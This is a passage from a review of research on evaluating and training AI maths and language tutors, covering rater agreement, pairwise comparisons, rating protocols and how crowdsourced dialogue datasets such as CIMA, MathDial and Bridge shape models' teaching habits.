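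| Study | Raters | What they judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maurya and colleagues, pilot | Four computer science postgraduates | 68 replies in 8 dialogues, on eight dimensions | 0.65 |
| Maurya and colleagues, main round | The same four, two per dialogue | 40 of the 192 dialogues | 0.71 (average) |
| Macina and colleagues, ratings | Three experts | 50 replies each: correctness | 0.69 |
| | | Equitable tutoring | 0.34 |
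| | | Coherence | 0.29 |
| Macina and colleagues, move labels | Two outside annotators | 102 teacher turns, four moves | 0.60 |
| | | The same turns, with focus and probing merged | 0.67 |
| Pal Chowdhury and colleagues | Five per pair, with reported teaching experience | 210 pairs of conversations, on four criteria | 0.11 to 0.25 |
| *SafeTutors*, crowd stage | Crowdworkers | Maths, physics and chemistry examples | 0.64 to 0.73 |

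The MRBench annotators answered narrow questions about a single reply, while Pal Chowdhury and colleagues asked for an overall preference on broad qualities such as empathy. They chose broad criteria because they found MRBench's too precise for ranking two conversations, and they expected personal taste to play a part. Because the tasks differed so much, comparing the two studies doesn't show that computer scientists judge teaching better than teachers do.

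MRBench's main-round figure also covers only about a fifth of the dialogues. Only one person labelled the rest, so most labels reflect a single opinion. The difference between 0.65 and 0.71 is weak evidence that the annotators improved, because 0.65 is a Fleiss' kappa for four people and 0.71 is an average of Cohen's kappas for pairs. Maurya and colleagues cite McHugh in calling 0.71 substantial, although it falls short of what McHugh would call strong.

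In SafeTutors, average agreement fell from 0.81 in the first stage to 0.73 in the second and 0.68 in the crowd stage. The annotators had less specialist training at each later stage, but the task also became more subjective, so either or both could explain the drop. Agreement was 0.03 to 0.06 higher for single turns than for whole conversations. In a longer dialogue, annotators may disagree about whether an early turn is the start of a problem or a reasonable attempt at scaffolding.

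### Why raters disagree

Low agreement can mean that the raters were careless, that the criterion was vague, or that the raters have different views of good teaching. Kappa alone does not identify the cause, but the other results often narrow it down.

In the MathDial ratings, the same three experts reached an agreement of 0.69 on correctness but only 0.34 on equitable tutoring. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the low figure, because inattentive raters would have done badly on both. Part of the difference may come from the scales, since correctness had two options and equitable tutoring had three. Unless it is weighted, kappa counts ratings of 2 and 3 as the same size of disagreement as ratings of 1 and 3.

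Kappa for coherence is probably low because one label dominated. Four of the five tutors averaged at least 2.84 out of 3, so nearly all their replies must have received the top label, and kappa can be low in such cases even when raters usually agree. The experts may have agreed on coherence most of the time. This explanation is weaker for equitable tutoring, where the tutors' averages were much further apart and the raters had real differences to detect. The wording is a more likely cause there, because "room for exploring the problem" leaves each rater to decide how much room is enough.

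Annotators agree less when the boundary between two labels is vague, as the move labels in MathDial show. Its teachers had to select a move before they wrote each turn, and two outside annotators later labelled 102 of these turns from the text. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.60, but their agreement with the teachers was only 0.49 and 0.34. Macina and colleagues then merged focus and probing into a single scaffolding category, without relabelling any turns. Agreement between the two annotators rose to 0.67, and their agreement with the teachers rose to 0.75 and 0.55. The annotators could recognise scaffolding but often couldn't tell which kind the teacher had intended, and a question such as "Are you sure you need to add here?" can be both. However, the merged label no longer separates a tutor who simplifies a task from one who makes the student confront a difficulty.

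Experts can also agree on a diagnosis but disagree about what to do next. For *Teaching Spell Checkers to Teach* (2025), ten experts assessed a system that helps people learn from their spelling mistakes. All ten gave the same rating to the system's reasoning in 74.7% of cases, but to its proposed teaching action in only 26.7%. The researchers conclude that teachers who accept the same principles often prefer different next steps. These figures exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because the reasoning averaged 4.90 with hardly any low ratings, and ratings that high will often match by chance. If ten people each independently give the top mark 95% of the time, all ten will give it in 60% of cases. The actions still averaged 4.32, so the experts mostly approved of them but differed over how much.

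Annotators sometimes disagree because the text itself is hard to judge. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which is about annotation in general, separated easy texts from hard ones, on which language models disagreed with each other. Agreement between subject experts fell from 93% on the easy texts to 60% on the hard ones. Agreement between attentive non-experts fell similarly, so hiring better-qualified people would not have removed much of the disagreement.

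Averaging scores from enough raters reduces the effect of disagreement between individuals. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), experienced tutors rated replies to maths mistakes, and the average scores of six raters had a reliability of 0.81 in one set of conversations and 0.77 in another. These are intraclass correlations, which measure how far scores reflect real differences between replies rather than differences between raters. By the standard conversion, a single tutor's ratings would have a reliability of only about 0.4, or about 0.2 for whether a reply sounded human. This makes the average of six usable, but not one tutor's rating alone. However, if half of the teachers want a hint and half want an explanation, the average does not reflect what any of them prefers.

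Annotators can agree closely and still be wrong. If they train together, they can learn a shared convention, such as marking every question as guidance, and apply it consistently even to questions that don't help the student. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), a paper on language models that label tutoring dialogue, makes this point in its title, and it applies to human annotators too.

### Choosing between two replies

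In *The AI Teacher Test*, Tack and Piech (2022) asked annotators to choose between replies instead of rating them. They took 52 moments from the English chatroom lessons when the teacher was drawing out or supporting a student's understanding. Each moment had three possible replies, from the real teacher, the chatbot Blender and OpenAI's GPT-3. They recruited 120 people in Britain and the United States through Prolific and did not require teaching experience. Each person saw pairs of replies in random order and chose which was more likely to come from a teacher, which showed more understanding of the student and which helped the student more.

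To turn the choices into scores, Tack and Piech used the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives each reply a strength *α* and assumes that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

*p*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*α*(A) − *α*(B)))).

Two replies of equal strength each win half the time. A reply that is stronger by 1 wins about 73% of the time, and one that is stronger by 2 wins about 88%. The estimated strengths are the values that best fit the choices. Adding the same amount to both strengths doesn't change these percentages, so a high score shows only that a reply did better than the ones it was compared with, which may all have been bad.

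Some people tend to pick whichever reply comes first. The researchers added a constant to the formula to measure this tendency. They also removed seven participants who clearly favoured one position regardless of content, which left about 11 judgments for each pair of replies.

On helping the student, Blender scored 0.75 lower than the real teachers on average and GPT-3 scored 0.93 lower. These numbers are differences in *α*, which is on a log-odds scale. Under the formula, a rater would prefer the teacher's reply to Blender's about 68% of the time (roughly 60% to 75%, using the reported 95% interval) and to GPT-3's about 72% of the time (roughly 64% to 78%).

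The percentages apply to a moment with an average gap, but real gaps varied a lot. The percentages are also probably a little too close to 50%, because the researchers randomly assigned each "I cannot tell" answer to one of the replies and used a statistical method that pulls uncertain strength estimates towards zero.

The test is better at comparing tutors than at grading single replies. The teachers' helpfulness score was above zero for 78% of the moments, but the 95% interval excluded zero for only 14%. At one moment, the student correctly completes a sentence with "excitement". The real teacher replies "ok good!" and sets another sentence with a gap, about the coronavirus. Blender praises the word, repeats it and asks whether the student has any more. Raters strongly preferred Blender, whose strength for helping was 1.52 against the teacher's −0.61. By the formula, Blender would win 89%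 of such comparisons. A language teacher might have chosen differently, because the real teacher's new exercise makes the student find another word, while Blender's reply is mostly pleasant conversation.

*The BEA 2023 Shared Task on Generating AI Teacher Responses* (Tack, Kochmar and colleagues, 2023) reused the method for a competition between AI systems, this time with 298 raters who worked in education or training and were native speakers of English. They compared the three systems with the best automatic scores with each other and with the real teacher at 273 moments. Three raters judged each pair, and the teacher ranked last.

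This reverses the 2022 result, and the organisers suggest that the change of raters may explain it. Some of the educators called the teacher's typing errors and casual spelling unprofessional. That is a fair criticism of a written document, but the teacher was chatting live, and a typo hardly affects how much a student learns from a question. Another possible explanation is that the three systems ran on GPT-4 and late versions of GPT-3, which were much better than the 2022 models. Since raters and models changed together, the two studies can't show how much each contributed. To find out, researchers would need both kinds of rater to judge the same replies.

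### What sways raters

Pal Chowdhury and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of human and AI tutors. The human tutoring came from MathDial, and the AI tutor was MWPTutor, which puts a fixed structure around GPT-4 to stop it from giving wrong feedback. The researchers added this structure because they had found problems in 6 of 30 conversations with plain GPT-4o and saw no point in comparing how a tutor talks to students if it misinforms them. Both tutors taught the same simulated student. Five annotators compared each of 210 pairs and could rate the two as equal.

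| Criterion | LLM tutor's lead in votes | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 13 percentage points | Yes |
| Conciseness | 11 points | Yes |
| Scaffolding | 11 points | Yes |
| Engagement | 5 points | No |

For empathy, 80% of annotators preferred the LLM tutor more often than the human one, a figure highlighted in the abstract. It includes annotators who leaned only slightly towards the LLM, so the 13-point lead is a better guide to the likely result of any one comparison. If nobody had answered "equal", that lead would correspond to about 56 votes in 100 for the LLM and 44 for the human.

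Annotators judged the LLM tutor more concise than the human tutors, although its full conversations were longer in 135 of the 210 pairs and shorter in only 68. When the human's conversation was shorter, annotators chose it as more concise only 40% of the time. Annotators had seen only the openings, so the human tutors may have started slowly and sped up later, partly by telling students more. In 45 of the conversations, the human tutors revealed something in 40 turns, while the LLM tutor revealed nothing.

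Oddly, annotators gave the human teachers lower scaffolding ratings when the teachers had marked more turns as scaffolding. The researchers don't know why. Teachers may have asked more questions when the student was already confused, which would make the openings with the most scaffolding also look the least successful.

An annotator's general impression of a tutor seems to have affected their answers on separate criteria. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues found that one annotator's answers on different criteria agreed more than different annotators' answers on the same criterion. Someone who liked a tutor's tone may also have called it concise. Typing errors may have made the human tutors look less engaged, as they did in the BEA competition. The human tutors also knew that their student was a machine, so they had less reason to be kind. The study is good evidence that a well-constrained LLM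 tutor's messages read at least as well as these human tutors' messages in the first few turns, but much weaker evidence that it teaches as well.

*Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* looks statistically for features of a reply that influence its rating. The data are 2,444 replies by experts, novices and seven language models to 296 conversations from an extended version of MRBench. Each reply's rating is the sum of its human labels for identifying the mistake, locating it, giving guidance and being actionable. The researchers compared replies to the same student turn, so an easy problem could not favour one tutor. Each coefficient is the change in rating associated with an increase of one standard deviation in a feature.

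| Feature of the reply | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Varied vocabulary | +0.65 |
| Pressing the student for accuracy | +0.59 |
| Restating what the student said | +0.35 |
| Pressing the student for reasoning | +0.21 |
| Easy to read | +0.08 (could be chance) |
| Length | +0.07 (could be chance) |
| Politeness | −0.16 |
| "Agentic" language, about intention and action | −0.69 |

Raters did not favour longer replies once the other features were taken into account. But the prompt had limited the language models to one sentence, so this is little evidence of how raters would judge a tutor that writes three paragraphs. Raters favoured varied vocabulary, which the models used more than the experts did. The models were also more polite than the experts and pressed students less for accuracy and reasoning.

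The most polite reply praised the student for summarising the lesson and offered to go over any questions. The reply with the highest score for agentic language was "Great job on your progress; let's tackle the next challenge together!" Both ignore the student's mistake, so they must receive lower marks under the rating scheme, and the penalty for politeness does not mean that the annotators disliked kindness. When the researchers analysed the four dimensions separately, politeness went with lower ratings only for actionability. A tutor who praises the working and then points to the wrong step need not lose marks.

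Classifiers, models trained to recognise a feature, scored most of these features. The researchers checked each classifier against human labels for the 25 replies it scored highest and the 25 it scored lowest, which should be the easiest cases. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier for pressing for accuracy reached only 0.61, while the one for restating reached 0.83. The large coefficient for pressing for accuracy may therefore partly reflect something else, such as asking the student any question about the next step. Together, the eight features explained 24% of the variation in ratings.

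### What a sound protocol would contain

Most of these problems have known remedies, though few studies use all of them.

1. Match the raters to the question. People who know the subject can judge correctness, but guidance and learning opportunity call for people who have taught students of that age. Researchers should verify this experience themselves and report it. Students should judge whether a reply is clear and encouraging to them.
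2. Show the raters what the tutor knew, including the problem, the student's own working and the conversation so far. Reference solutions help raters to spot errors.
3. Hide which tutor wrote each reply, and randomise the order. Because typing errors can give a human away, a useful check is to have some raters see a corrected copy and compare the scores.
4. Practise on replies that will not count. Raters should discuss their differences, and the researchers should revise the wording until the remaining disagreements are about teaching. They should then freeze the rubric and collect the final labels before any further discussion.
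5. Have at least two people, and preferably more, rate every reply independently. If that costs too much, a random sample should overlap. With the same pattern of answers as in the 50-reply example, 400 replies would narrow the 95% range for kappa to about 0.25 to 0.50.
6. Report results for each criterion separately, with raw agreement, kappa and how often raters used each label. An average can hide a criterion on which nobody agreed.
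7. Keep every rater's answer and ask for a short reason when they differ. A majority vote erases the evidence that teachers wanted different things.
8. Combine ratings with choices between pairs if the aim is to pick a tutor. The choices separate tutors whose ratings are nearly equal, and the ratings show whether the winner is good enough to use.

Zhao and colleagues followed much of this for the 180 tutor turns that people labelled in their fairness study. Three annotators refined the rubric over four workshops. The published agreement is based on the labels they gave after the rubric was final, before they discussed those labels. They did not know which tutor had written each turn. But all three were researchers in AI for education, so their agreement doesn't show whether classroom teachers would apply the rubric the same way.

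## How crowdsourced dialogues pass on poor teaching

A model that learns to tutor from recorded dialogues learns from whoever played the tutor. In CIMA, the collection of Italian exercises behind the 2023 study, crowdworkers played that role, and annotators found that their replies left students little room to think. *Opportunities and Challenges in Neural Dialog Tutoring* suggests that models trained on CIMA had the same weakness because they learned from these replies. There is good evidence that the models copied the crowdworkers' teaching, but much less for the explanation's other assumption, that crowdwork made the teaching poor.

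### How the researchers collected CIMA

Stasaski and colleagues recruited tutors and students on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them the equivalent of $8 an hour. Only people who knew no Italian could be students, and the tutors didn't need to know any. A tutor's screen showed the picture, the correct answer, the conversation so far, and a fact sheet with the vocabulary and grammar rules for the exercise.

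Tutors and students never talked to each other directly. The researchers wanted three different replies to each student message, since there is more than one good way to respond, and they collected them in four rounds:

1. Students worked through exercises and immediately received replies from a stored pool. At the start, this pool contained only replies that the researchers had written.
2. The researchers then showed the conversations to tutors, three for each student message. Each tutor wrote a reply and labelled its move.
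3. The new replies joined the pool for the next round. If another student wrote something similar, the software could reuse one of them, replacing its vocabulary with words from the new exercise.

In each task, a tutor replied to five different students. By the time the tutor wrote a reply, the student had already received a different one and moved on. Tutors could see how a student had done so far but never found out whether their own hint helped. A teacher in a live lesson usually finds out from the student's next message and can then try something else.

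The tutors may also have picked up their style from the conversations they read. In the exercises on prepositional phrases, which the 2023 study used, the software answered wrong guesses and questions with the researchers' replies every time in the first round and still 65% of the time in the last. For a wrong guess, it chose a reply that contained vocabulary missing from the student's attempt. A reader with no teaching experience could reasonably conclude that tutors are supposed to supply the missing words.

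### What the crowdworkers wrote

In the exercises on prepositional phrases, 209 tutors wrote 2,880 replies. CIMA also has a simpler set in which students name coloured shapes. The table shows how often tutors labelled their own replies with each move, and a reply could have more than one label.

| Move | Prepositional phrases | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | 1,733 | 1,002 |
| Correction | 828 | 534 |
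| Question | 824 | 882 |
| Confirmation | 436 | 854 |
| Other | 59 | 37 |

The tutors gave more than twice as many hints as questions when teaching prepositional phrases, but nearly equal numbers of each when teaching shapes. The researchers hired tutors for both sets in the same way, so the exercise must have influenced how people taught.

In CIMA, a "hint" often gives the student the answer they asked for. Stasaski and colleagues' own example of a hint tells the student that "tree" is "l'albero" and explains why. He and Xu (2025), in *Automated Classification of Tutors' Dialogue Acts Using Generative AI*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 label CIMA's replies, and one of their prompts defined a hint as answering the student's question or providing additional information. By that definition, a tutor who replies "rosa" when a student asks how to say "pink" is giving a hint. A comparable reply about a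 maths problem would probably count as telling under MathDial's labels. Stasaski and colleagues acknowledge that their labels also combine corrections that supply the right form with corrections that point out the error and let the student fix it.

The three tutors who answered each message chose exactly the same moves in 212 of 1,174 cases, or 18%. If each had chosen at random from the overall mix of moves, all three would have agreed about 6% of the time. Agreement depended mainly on what the student had just done. After a question, all three agreed in 36.8% of cases, usually on a hint. After a guess, they agreed in only 6.4%, although a wrong guess is when the tutor most needs to work out what went wrong. Stasaski and colleagues suggest the disagreement may reflect different teaching strategies. The tutors may also have been unsure what to do, or have understood the labels differently.

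The quality checks could catch careless work but not poor teaching. Workers needed a 95% approval rate on at least 1,000 earlier tasks, and they could not submit a blank reply or copy from the conversation. The researchers read a sample of each worker's replies, and students could flag any that made no sense, and they flagged about 4%. A tutor who supplied the missing word every time would pass all of these checks.

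The dataset contains a rough sign of learning. Over a 20-turn session, students needed on average 0.7 fewer turns to reach their last correct answer than their first. The researchers point out that students may simply have become more efficient at asking the system questions. A student who discovers that asking "How do you say 'behind'?" produces the word can finish sooner without remembering any more Italian.

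### How a model picks up a tutor's habits

Both the 2023 study and MathDial trained their models to predict the reference reply, a method called maximum-likelihood training. For a reply *y* with words *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the model minimises

loss = −Σ log *p*(*yₙ* | *y*₁, …, *yₙ*₋₁, *a*, *H*, *K*),

where *a* is the teacher move, *H* the conversation so far and *K* the teaching material. The sum runs over all the words in the reply. The loss is small when the model considers the reference reply likely and large when it doesn't.

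If the reference reply to the student in the pencil problem is "The answer is 29" and the model gives it a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6 (using natural logarithms). Raising the probability to 50% reduces the loss to 0.7. Since the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, training also makes other replies less likely, including "What does your 15 count?" That question might teach the student more, but the formula contains nothing about the student, so giving this reply doesn't lower the loss.

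Over many examples, this method also teaches the model how often tutors use each move. Suppose that in ten similar situations the tutors gave six hints, three corrections and one question. With *p*(hint), *p*(correction) and *p*(question) as the model's probabilities, the average loss for choosing the move is

−(0.6 log *p*(hint) + 0.3 log *p*(correction) + 0.1 log *p*(question)).

This is lowest when the three probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A perfectly trained model would therefore reproduce its tutors' habits, including how rarely they ask questions.

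Rare moves can still disappear when the model writes its reply. If it always chooses the most probable move, it gives a hint in all ten situations and never asks a question. If it instead chooses at random according to its probabilities, it would still ask a question only one time in ten. The 2023 researchers used beam search, which also favours common moves. It keeps several candidate replies (ten, in their case) and outputs the most probable one overall.

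This would explain why the 2023 model asked fewer follow-up questions than its human tutors. It also never chose "other", the rarest label. The model asked too few questions even though it had learned how to phrase them. When the researchers supplied the move, a classifier identified it slightly more reliably in the replies of BART-base, their main small model, than in the crowdworkers' own, with scores of 81.0 and 78.3 out of 100.

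A model may stop asking questions for reasons other than tutors' habits. One model in the 2023 study received extra signals that pushed it to stay close to the fact sheet, and its score for following the requested move dropped to 63.0. According to the study, follow-up questions share little wording with the fact sheet, so these signals favoured hints. Trying to make a tutor more accurate can therefore make it tell students more, whoever wrote the training data.

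The model's choices matched the human tutors' far better on CIMA (a score of 71.2) than on the teachers' English lessons in the Teacher-Student Chatroom Corpus (21.8). This gap does not measure how much harder real teachers are to imitate, because the English lessons also have many more possible moves, and a teacher's reply follows 68 earlier turns on average, compared with fewer than 5 in CIMA.

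Even the 71.2 is hard to interpret. CIMA's three tutors chose the same moves in only 18% of cases. A model that always picked the most popular choice could match a randomly chosen tutor at most 73% of the time, and only if at least two of the three agreed in every case. A score so close to that limit probably includes credit for partial matches, such as predicting "hint" for a reply labelled as both a hint and a correction.

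### MathDial: people with teaching experience

Macina and colleagues designed MathDial partly to avoid CIMA's weaknesses. They hired 91 people who reported teaching experience through Prolific, and paid the final group the equivalent of $12 an hour. Recruits read guidelines on productive tutoring and had to get full marks on a test. The researchers then read several of each recruit's conversations to check whether the recruit taught well and used a variety of scaffolding questions, which nobody had checked for CIMA.

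The tutors also had better information about the student. For each maths problem, the researchers had ChatGPT generate 50 solutions and kept the most frequent wrong one as the student's starting point. Before starting the conversation, the tutor compared it with the correct solution, marked the line with the first error and classified the error. A language model then played the student live, so the tutor could see how it responded to each question.

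Macina and colleagues report that tutors taught in more varied ways when they had to choose a move before writing each turn, though they give no comparative figures. A tutor who must choose between "probing" and "telling" before typing at least has to consider asking a question. CIMA's tutors also labelled their replies, but didn't have to choose the label first. In Macina and colleagues' dialogues, focus questions made up 37% of the tutors' turns and telling was the least common move.

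Three annotators then rated the teachers' replies and those of four models. Three of the models had been trained on MathDial, and the fourth, ChatGPT, was only prompted.

| Source of the reply | Coherence (1 to 3) | Share of correct replies | Equitable tutoring (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers (reference replies) | 2.94 | 98% | 2.42 |
| Flan-T5, 780 million parameters | 2.85 | 89% | 2.19 |
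| Flan-T5, 3 billion parameters | 2.84 | 91% | 2.18 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 2.61 | 72% | 1.95 |
| ChatGPT (2023) | 2.89 | 43% | 1.43 |

The two Flan-T5 models came close to the teachers on equitable tutoring but didn't surpass them, as expected from imitation. The larger model did no better than the smaller one. ChatGPT was more coherent than any of the trained models but far worse on the other two criteria. The annotators agreed only modestly about equitable tutoring, but the gap of about 0.75 between ChatGPT and Flan-T5 is large on a scale that spans only two points.

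Part of the trained models' score may come from the teachers. As the paper defines the task, the model's input includes the move that the teacher chose at that point, so a model told to probe has already been given much of the teaching decision. About 60% of the test problems had also appeared in training, and the models matched the teachers' wording less closely on new ones. For the smaller Flan-T5, a standard measure of overlap in wording fell from 11.3 on familiar problems to 6.9 on new ones.

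These ratings are good evidence that a small model can learn a better tutoring style from better dialogues. They don't compare teachers' dialogues with crowdworkers', because no model in the table was trained on CIMA.

### More precise labels

A teacher's turn may do several things at once, so a single label describes it only crudely. Petukhova and Kochmar (2025), in *Intent Matters*, cite a turn from MathDial in which the teacher acknowledges the student's answer, points out a difficulty, offers an analogy with a birthday cake and asks for another approach. The teacher labelled the whole turn "probing". Some labels also seem wrong, such as "generic" for a request to explain how the student got 22.

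Petukhova and Kochmar split the turns in 500 training dialogues into shorter segments and had GPT-4o label each segment with one of eleven intentions, such as "seeking self correction" or "revealing strategy". They then trained one copy of a small Mistral model with the new labels and another with the original four labels. Four annotators compared 30 pairs of replies and, by majority vote, preferred the model with eleven labels in 17 of them. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because the 95% confidence interval for that share is about 39% to 73%.

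The comparison also favours the model with more labels, because each model received a label for the teacher's actual next turn and a more precise label reveals more about that turn. In one example, the student has reached the correct total and the teacher replies, "Thats right." The model with four labels received only "generic" and unnecessarily repeated the previous question. The model with more labels received "revealing answer" and wrote "Correct." In a real lesson, another program would first have to choose the label, which is the difficult part of teaching.

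### Bridge: recording the expert's reasons

Move labels describe what a teacher did but not what the teacher had noticed about the student. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, tried to record this as well. They worked with four experienced maths teachers over several months, asking them to improve novice tutors' replies and explain their changes. From these discussions they developed three decisions that an expert makes before replying:

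- the type of error, such as a guess, a misread question, a careless slip or a nearly correct idea;
- the strategy, such as simplifying the question or asking the student to explain;
- the intention behind the strategy, such as diagnosing the mistake or motivating the student.

The intention matters because a teacher can use the same strategy for different purposes, such as asking a question to find out what the student thinks or to hint that something is wrong. The model receives all three decisions instead of a single move *a*, and generates a reply from *p*(*y* | *H*, error, strategy, intention).

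The resulting dataset, Bridge, contains 700 excerpts from real online sessions with children in grades one to five, mostly in schools that serve low-income families. Each excerpt has the novice tutor's original reply, the experts' decisions and two expert replies. The teachers who wrote the expert replies earned $40 an hour, five times as much as CIMA's tutors.

In one excerpt, a child said that 15 − 6 is 11. The novice replied, "That was a good effort." GPT-4, without any decisions to guide it, told the child that 11 was correct. The expert said the answer was close and counted down six numbers from 15. This explanation is clear, but it gives away the answer, 9, and leaves the child nothing to work out. An annotator rating how much room a reply leaves the child to think would probably give even the expert a low score.

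Wang and colleagues asked teachers recruited through Prolific to compare replies with the novice's original and rate which was more useful, more caring and more human-sounding, and which they would rather use. Scores run from −2 to 2, where 0 means no better than the novice. The experts averaged 1.02, and the models scored as follows.

| Decisions the model received | GPT-4 | Llama 2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 |
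|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| The experts' | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Its own | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Random | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.17 |

GPT-4 did considerably better with expert decisions than with none, and worse with random ones, so the benefit came from suitable decisions rather than a longer prompt. It did just as well when it first chose the error type, strategy and intention itself as it did with the experts' decisions. GPT-3.5 did worse with its own decisions than with none. The researchers attributed this to poor choices, since it overwhelmingly chose to correct the mistake directly.

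All three models received these decisions in their prompts and were not trained on them. Bridge therefore shows that a capable model can tutor better without new training data if it must diagnose the mistake before replying.

### Recordings of real tutoring

MathDial has experienced tutors but no human students, and Bridge contains only short excerpts of tutoring with children. In 2025 and 2026, researchers turned to recordings of complete lessons. *TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) used more than 100,000 hours of online sessions from Polygence, a company that matches students with highly educated tutors for projects lasting several months. Perczel and Chow co-founded and run the company.

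They first measured how the company's human tutors differed from language models. They simulated the language models' conversations using a student model trained on real students' turns.

| Measure | Human tutors | Most untrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Student's share of the words | Close to 30% | 5–15% |
| Words per tutor turn | 72 | 150–300 |
| Questions per turn that contains a question | 1.5 | 3–4 |
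| Turns before the tutor ends the conversation | 150–160 | 30–80 |

They then trained versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o on the human tutors' turns. The trained models came closer to the human tutors on every measure. The students' share of the conversation doubled, and conversations had 50% more turns. The models quickly learned simple habits such as shorter turns, but needed much more training to get better at finding out about a student's background and goals.

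Maximum-likelihood training should produce such results, because the human targets are statistics of the training data. A model that copies talkative tutors would also move towards their averages. The figures confirm that large models pick up conversational habits from dialogues, as BART did, but not that students learn more. Perczel and colleagues cite an experiment on the same platform that linked more student talk to greater confidence and satisfaction, and they describe their measures as only proxies for good teaching. They also tested the trained models with members of their own team playing students, although they say that even people who know the field imitate students poorly.

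The Polygence recordings belong to the company, but Kizilcec, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) have begun a collection that other researchers can use, described in *Million Tutoring Moves (MTM)*. Its first release has 4,654 maths sessions, totalling more than 4,000 hours, from UPchieve, a nonprofit whose certified coaches give free online help to low-income middle and high school students. The students produced about a third of the text, a similar share to the Polygence sessions.

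Privacy is one reason such collections are rare. Kizilcec and colleagues trained two models to find names, schools and other identifying details, and replaced these with invented ones so that the conversations would still read naturally. In a test on 100 transcripts, the system found 97.7% of the details. The researchers replaced details instead of blanking them out partly because any real ones the system missed would be harder to spot.

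Nobody has yet rated the teaching in this release, and the researchers didn't train a tutor on it. Real sessions can contain rushed explanations and answers given away, and a model would imitate these as readily as the good turns. The release contains only text, although students and coaches could also draw on a whiteboard and sometimes talk. A coach's "now look at this part" may have been excellent teaching alongside a diagram, but a model trained only on the text might say it to a student who has nothing to look at.

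### Was crowdwork the cause?

None of these projects changed the tutors while keeping everything else the same, so they don't show that crowdwork causes poor teaching.

| Dialogues | Tutors | Students | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIMA | Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers | Italian words and phrases |
| Teacher-Student Chatroom Corpus | Teachers | Language learners | English |
| MathDial | People with reported teaching experience | A language model | Maths word problems |
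| Bridge | Novice tutors, with new replies by experienced teachers | Children in grades 1 to 5 | Maths |
| Polygence | Tutors with or studying for advanced degrees | Students | Research and creative projects |
| Million Tutoring Moves | Certified coaches | Middle and high school students | Maths |

CIMA differs from MathDial in its tutors, but also in its subject, its fact sheet, the researchers' ready-made replies and the lack of a live student. Any of these differences could have left students less room to think. Stasaski and colleagues left open how crowdworkers' teaching compares with that of real tutors. Later papers describe CIMA's teaching quality as low, but the 2023 study directly rated only 20 replies.

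The English chatroom lessons seem to be only weak evidence against blaming crowdwork for poor teaching. Real teachers gave them, and the 2023 study describes their teaching quality as low too, but it bases this on Tack and Piech's 2022 test, which only ranked replies against each other. The teachers did better than both chatbots in that test.

MathDial is a better counterexample. Macina and colleagues hired its tutors online for conversations of about six minutes each, so in that respect they were crowdworkers too. Petukhova and Kochmar still call them "expert human teachers", and the tutors' replies scored fairly well for equitable tutoring. This suggests that hiring people online isn't the problem alone. Teaching experience may have made the difference, but so may the training, the checks on their teaching or the live student.

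Bridge comes closest to a fair comparison of novices and experts, because both responded to the same mistakes. The experts' replies got much higher ratings, but the comparison exaggerates the effect of expertise because the novices were in a live session, while the experts had time to revise. The researchers had also asked the experts for useful and caring replies, which were two of the qualities the raters judged.

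Wang and colleagues put the novices at a further disadvantage by the way they selected excerpts. Tutors on the platform marked mistakes with ready-made phrases such as "Good try", and the researchers searched for these phrases to find their excerpts. The novices' empty praise therefore comes partly from the platform's wording and partly from the search. This selection also affects MRBench, whose novice tutors all come from Bridge.

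Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply with this dataset by training one copy of a model on the novices' replies and another on the experts', then having teachers compare the two models' replies to new mistakes without knowing which model wrote which. Wang and colleagues don't report such a comparison. They trained two small models but left out the results because the replies were so poor.

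### What carries over to current models

Most developers now build a tutor from a general model rather than from a few thousand crowdworkers' replies. The general model has learned from vast amounts of text and gone through preference training, in which people compare possible answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. How the model tutors can therefore depend on the preferences of people who were never asked to judge teaching.

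Perczel and colleagues argue that such models tutor poorly because developers ask annotators to favour complete answers that settle the matter in as few turns as possible. If they are right, preference training has repeated CIMA's problem on a much larger scale, with careful annotators following instructions that didn't require teaching.

This explanation is plausible but untested. Perczel and colleagues tried the education modes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offered in 2025 and found that they behaved very similarly. For example, they gave away answers and asked multiple-choice questions. The researchers suspect that the companies buy training data from the same suppliers. But the models also learned from much of the same public text, which has many worked solutions but few patient tutoring sessions. This could produce the same habits without any preference training.

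Current models can also change their behaviour more easily than BART could. BART learned tutoring only from CIMA, whereas a general model is trained on text about many ways to teach and can switch between them when asked. For example, GPT-4 improved after making its own diagnosis. The voice tutor for Scratch never gave a complete solution in a single turn after its developers told it not to, although it missed many of the children's errors.

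Perczel and colleagues had less success with instructions. They spent months refining prompts for a GPT-4 project tutor but couldn't get it to consistently vary its questions or avoid long blocks of text. They also tried newer models, and concluded in early 2025 that prompts were not enough. Those models are now old, and the company had a commercial reason to value its recordings, but the experience suggests that habits from training can persist despite clear instructions.

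According to Perczel and colleagues, Google's education team first fine-tuned models on examples of tutoring, and found conversations with paid contractors playing students too noisy to use. It later began training models to follow whatever teaching approach a teacher or developer describes, partly because ideal tutoring was so hard to define. A model trained this way depends less on the habits of the people who wrote its example dialogues and more on whether the person writing the instructions knows how to teach.

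Researchers could measure how much preference training contributes by giving the same student mistakes to one model before and after that stage and counting how often each version reveals the answer. Perczel and colleagues compared finished models with versions they had trained further, so their results can't separate the effect of preference training from that of the original training text.

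## Automatic scoring and its use in training

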